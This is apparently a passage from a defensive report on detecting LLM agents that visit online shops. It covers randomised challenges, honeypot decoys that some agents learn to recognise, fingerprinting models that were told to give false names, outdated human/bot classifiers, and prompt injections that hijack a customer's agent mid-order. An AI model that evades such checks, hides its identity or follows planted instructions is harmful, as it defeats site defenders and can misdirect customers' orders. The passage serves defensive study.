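Responding at random would be easier on customers than blocking everyone, but it would earn the shop about $60,000 less than challenging everyone. That money is only worth losing if attackers would otherwise learn to pass the challenge or avoid suspicion altogether.

The table omits how confusing this would be for honest users. A customer whose assistant works one day and fails the next cannot tell why. A developer trying to fix a faulty header in an honest agent learns as little from the responses as an attacker does. People who share an address with hundreds of others would face these problems more often, because their addresses attract more suspicion.

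Lee and Elmore announced these responses for the end of 2026 but gave no measurements of their effect on attackers or on wrongly suspected users. They also plan rules that Cloudflare can replace quickly and a detector that keeps learning from new traffic. Changing the rules would make what an attacker has learned obsolete, without treating two identical visitors differently on the same day.

### Recognising decoys

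A decoy works on a script because the script continues its sequence whether or not the target is plausible. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an LLM agent can weigh signs of deception and decide that a server isn't worth more effort.

*Rouxii* (2026) describes an AI agent for security testing that takes possible deception into account. *Say Shibboleth* reports that the agent correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions included specific signs to look for, and 19% when they didn't. This test is the clearest case of an LLM agent defeating a signal by its own judgement, although someone had to tell it what to look for. Anyone can study open-source honeypots to find such signs, but there is no published list of them for a fake password that a shop invents for itself.

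If attackers learn to avoid a decoy, the shop catches fewer of them, and each catch is weaker evidence of abuse. In the earlier example, 30% of abusive clients and one benign client in 10,000 tried a planted password, so a client that tried it had a 75% chance of being abusive. If 97% of the attackers who would have tried it now avoid it, only 0.9% of abusive clients still try it. A client that tries it then has about an 8% chance of being abusive, and most of the clients caught are confused assistants.

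Roh and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. Suspicion can also slow an attacker down. *Rouxii* recounts an experiment with 130 professional security testers, in which those told there might be decoys made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably pick the decoys out. Nobody yet knows whether LLM agents react the same way. An agent that avoids everything suspicious might also miss real weaknesses, which would help the defender just as much.

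There is little evidence on either side. Ghifiardi notes that few studies of decoys against LLM agents compare a system that has decoys with an equally secure one that doesn't.

Decoys can also help identify an agent that is trying to hide what it is. *Say Shibboleth* tested fake services that release what looks like a valuable credential only after the client does some work, such as writing a note explaining a change. Models differ in how they word and organise such notes. The notes, together with the names the agents gave, were enough to identify the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. A separate test, based on how the agents' software handled the service's responses, identified the right harness out of four in 92% of cases.

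The researchers then told six models to give a false name. The stated names became useless for identifying the models, but the writing still helped. Evidently, an agent told to hide its identity keeps some of its habits. The method only chooses among models the defender already has samples from, and it works best on an attacker who wants the credential enough to fill in the form.

### Outdated classifiers

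A classifier can fail without anyone trying to defeat it. Some classifiers were trained before LLM agents were common and have only two labels, human and bot. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested four of these, and three labeled 30% to 39% of AI agents as human. Adding a third label for agents eliminated this error.

The fourth classifier caught every agent even with two labels, but it did so by coincidence. It relied on traits such as missing scroll events, which aren't specific to agents. A developer who improved an agent's scrolling for some unrelated reason could make the agent much harder to catch.

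Scripts could stay the same for years, so their fingerprints remained useful. LLM agents change whenever their developers update the model or the harness. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change during their four-month study. The cross-harness tests showed that a classifier can identify a model well in one harness and do little better than chance in another.

Instructions can have a similar effect. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave four models a fixed shopping procedure that covered how to search, compare products and stop. A classifier trained on visits without this procedure fell from an F1 of 0.917 to 0.443 on visits that followed it. Retraining on visits that followed the procedure raised the score to 0.955. Training on both kinds of visit gave scores of 0.889 and 0.910, so a site doesn't have to know in advance which kind it will receive.

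Changing the server software matters much less. When the researchers did this for three models without retraining the classifier, it still scored 0.83 to 0.84.

Retraining is quick once a site has labelled examples. Fitting the classifier to 14 models took about three seconds, and about a third of the recorded visits were enough for nearly full accuracy. Collecting all the visits took about three days and $2,890 in fees for the commercial models. A large detection company could easily repeat that for every popular agent after each update.

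In the experiments, a classifier could catch up with a change when someone supplied correct labels. But a site can't label visits from an agent that a criminal built and never published until it notices that the agent exists. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest collecting visits that match no known model and adding them to the training data later. In their own tests, however, the classifier was only slightly better than chance at recognising most unfamiliar models as unfamiliar.

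### Benign agents hijacked mid-session

The last failure can happen without any disguise, because the client really is a customer's assistant. A script ignores instructions planted in the text it reads, but an LLM agent may follow them. Such a prompt injection can change the agent's task halfway through a visit while the account, address, browser and any signed identity stay the same.

A good history is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a person, because planted text can hijack an agent whatever the customer's record. Suppose one session in 1,000 at a shop involves a stolen account, but only one in 10,000 among customers with a long, clean record. If planted text also hijacks one agent session in 1,000, an agent acting for one of these trusted customers has about an 11 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, and about 10 of those 11 cases come from hijacking, which the clean record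 does not reduce. These rates are invented, and no one has published a real hijacking rate for visitors to an ordinary shop.

Hijacking works on some agents, since the simulated runs that Copty and colleagues used included successful attacks. Lugoloobi and colleagues also warn of injections matched to the visiting model, but they did not test this prediction.

The best sign available to the shop is a change in the agent's behavior, such as a new delivery address in the middle of a routine order. But a customer's change of mind looks the same in the log, so the shop still has to confirm risky changes with the customer.
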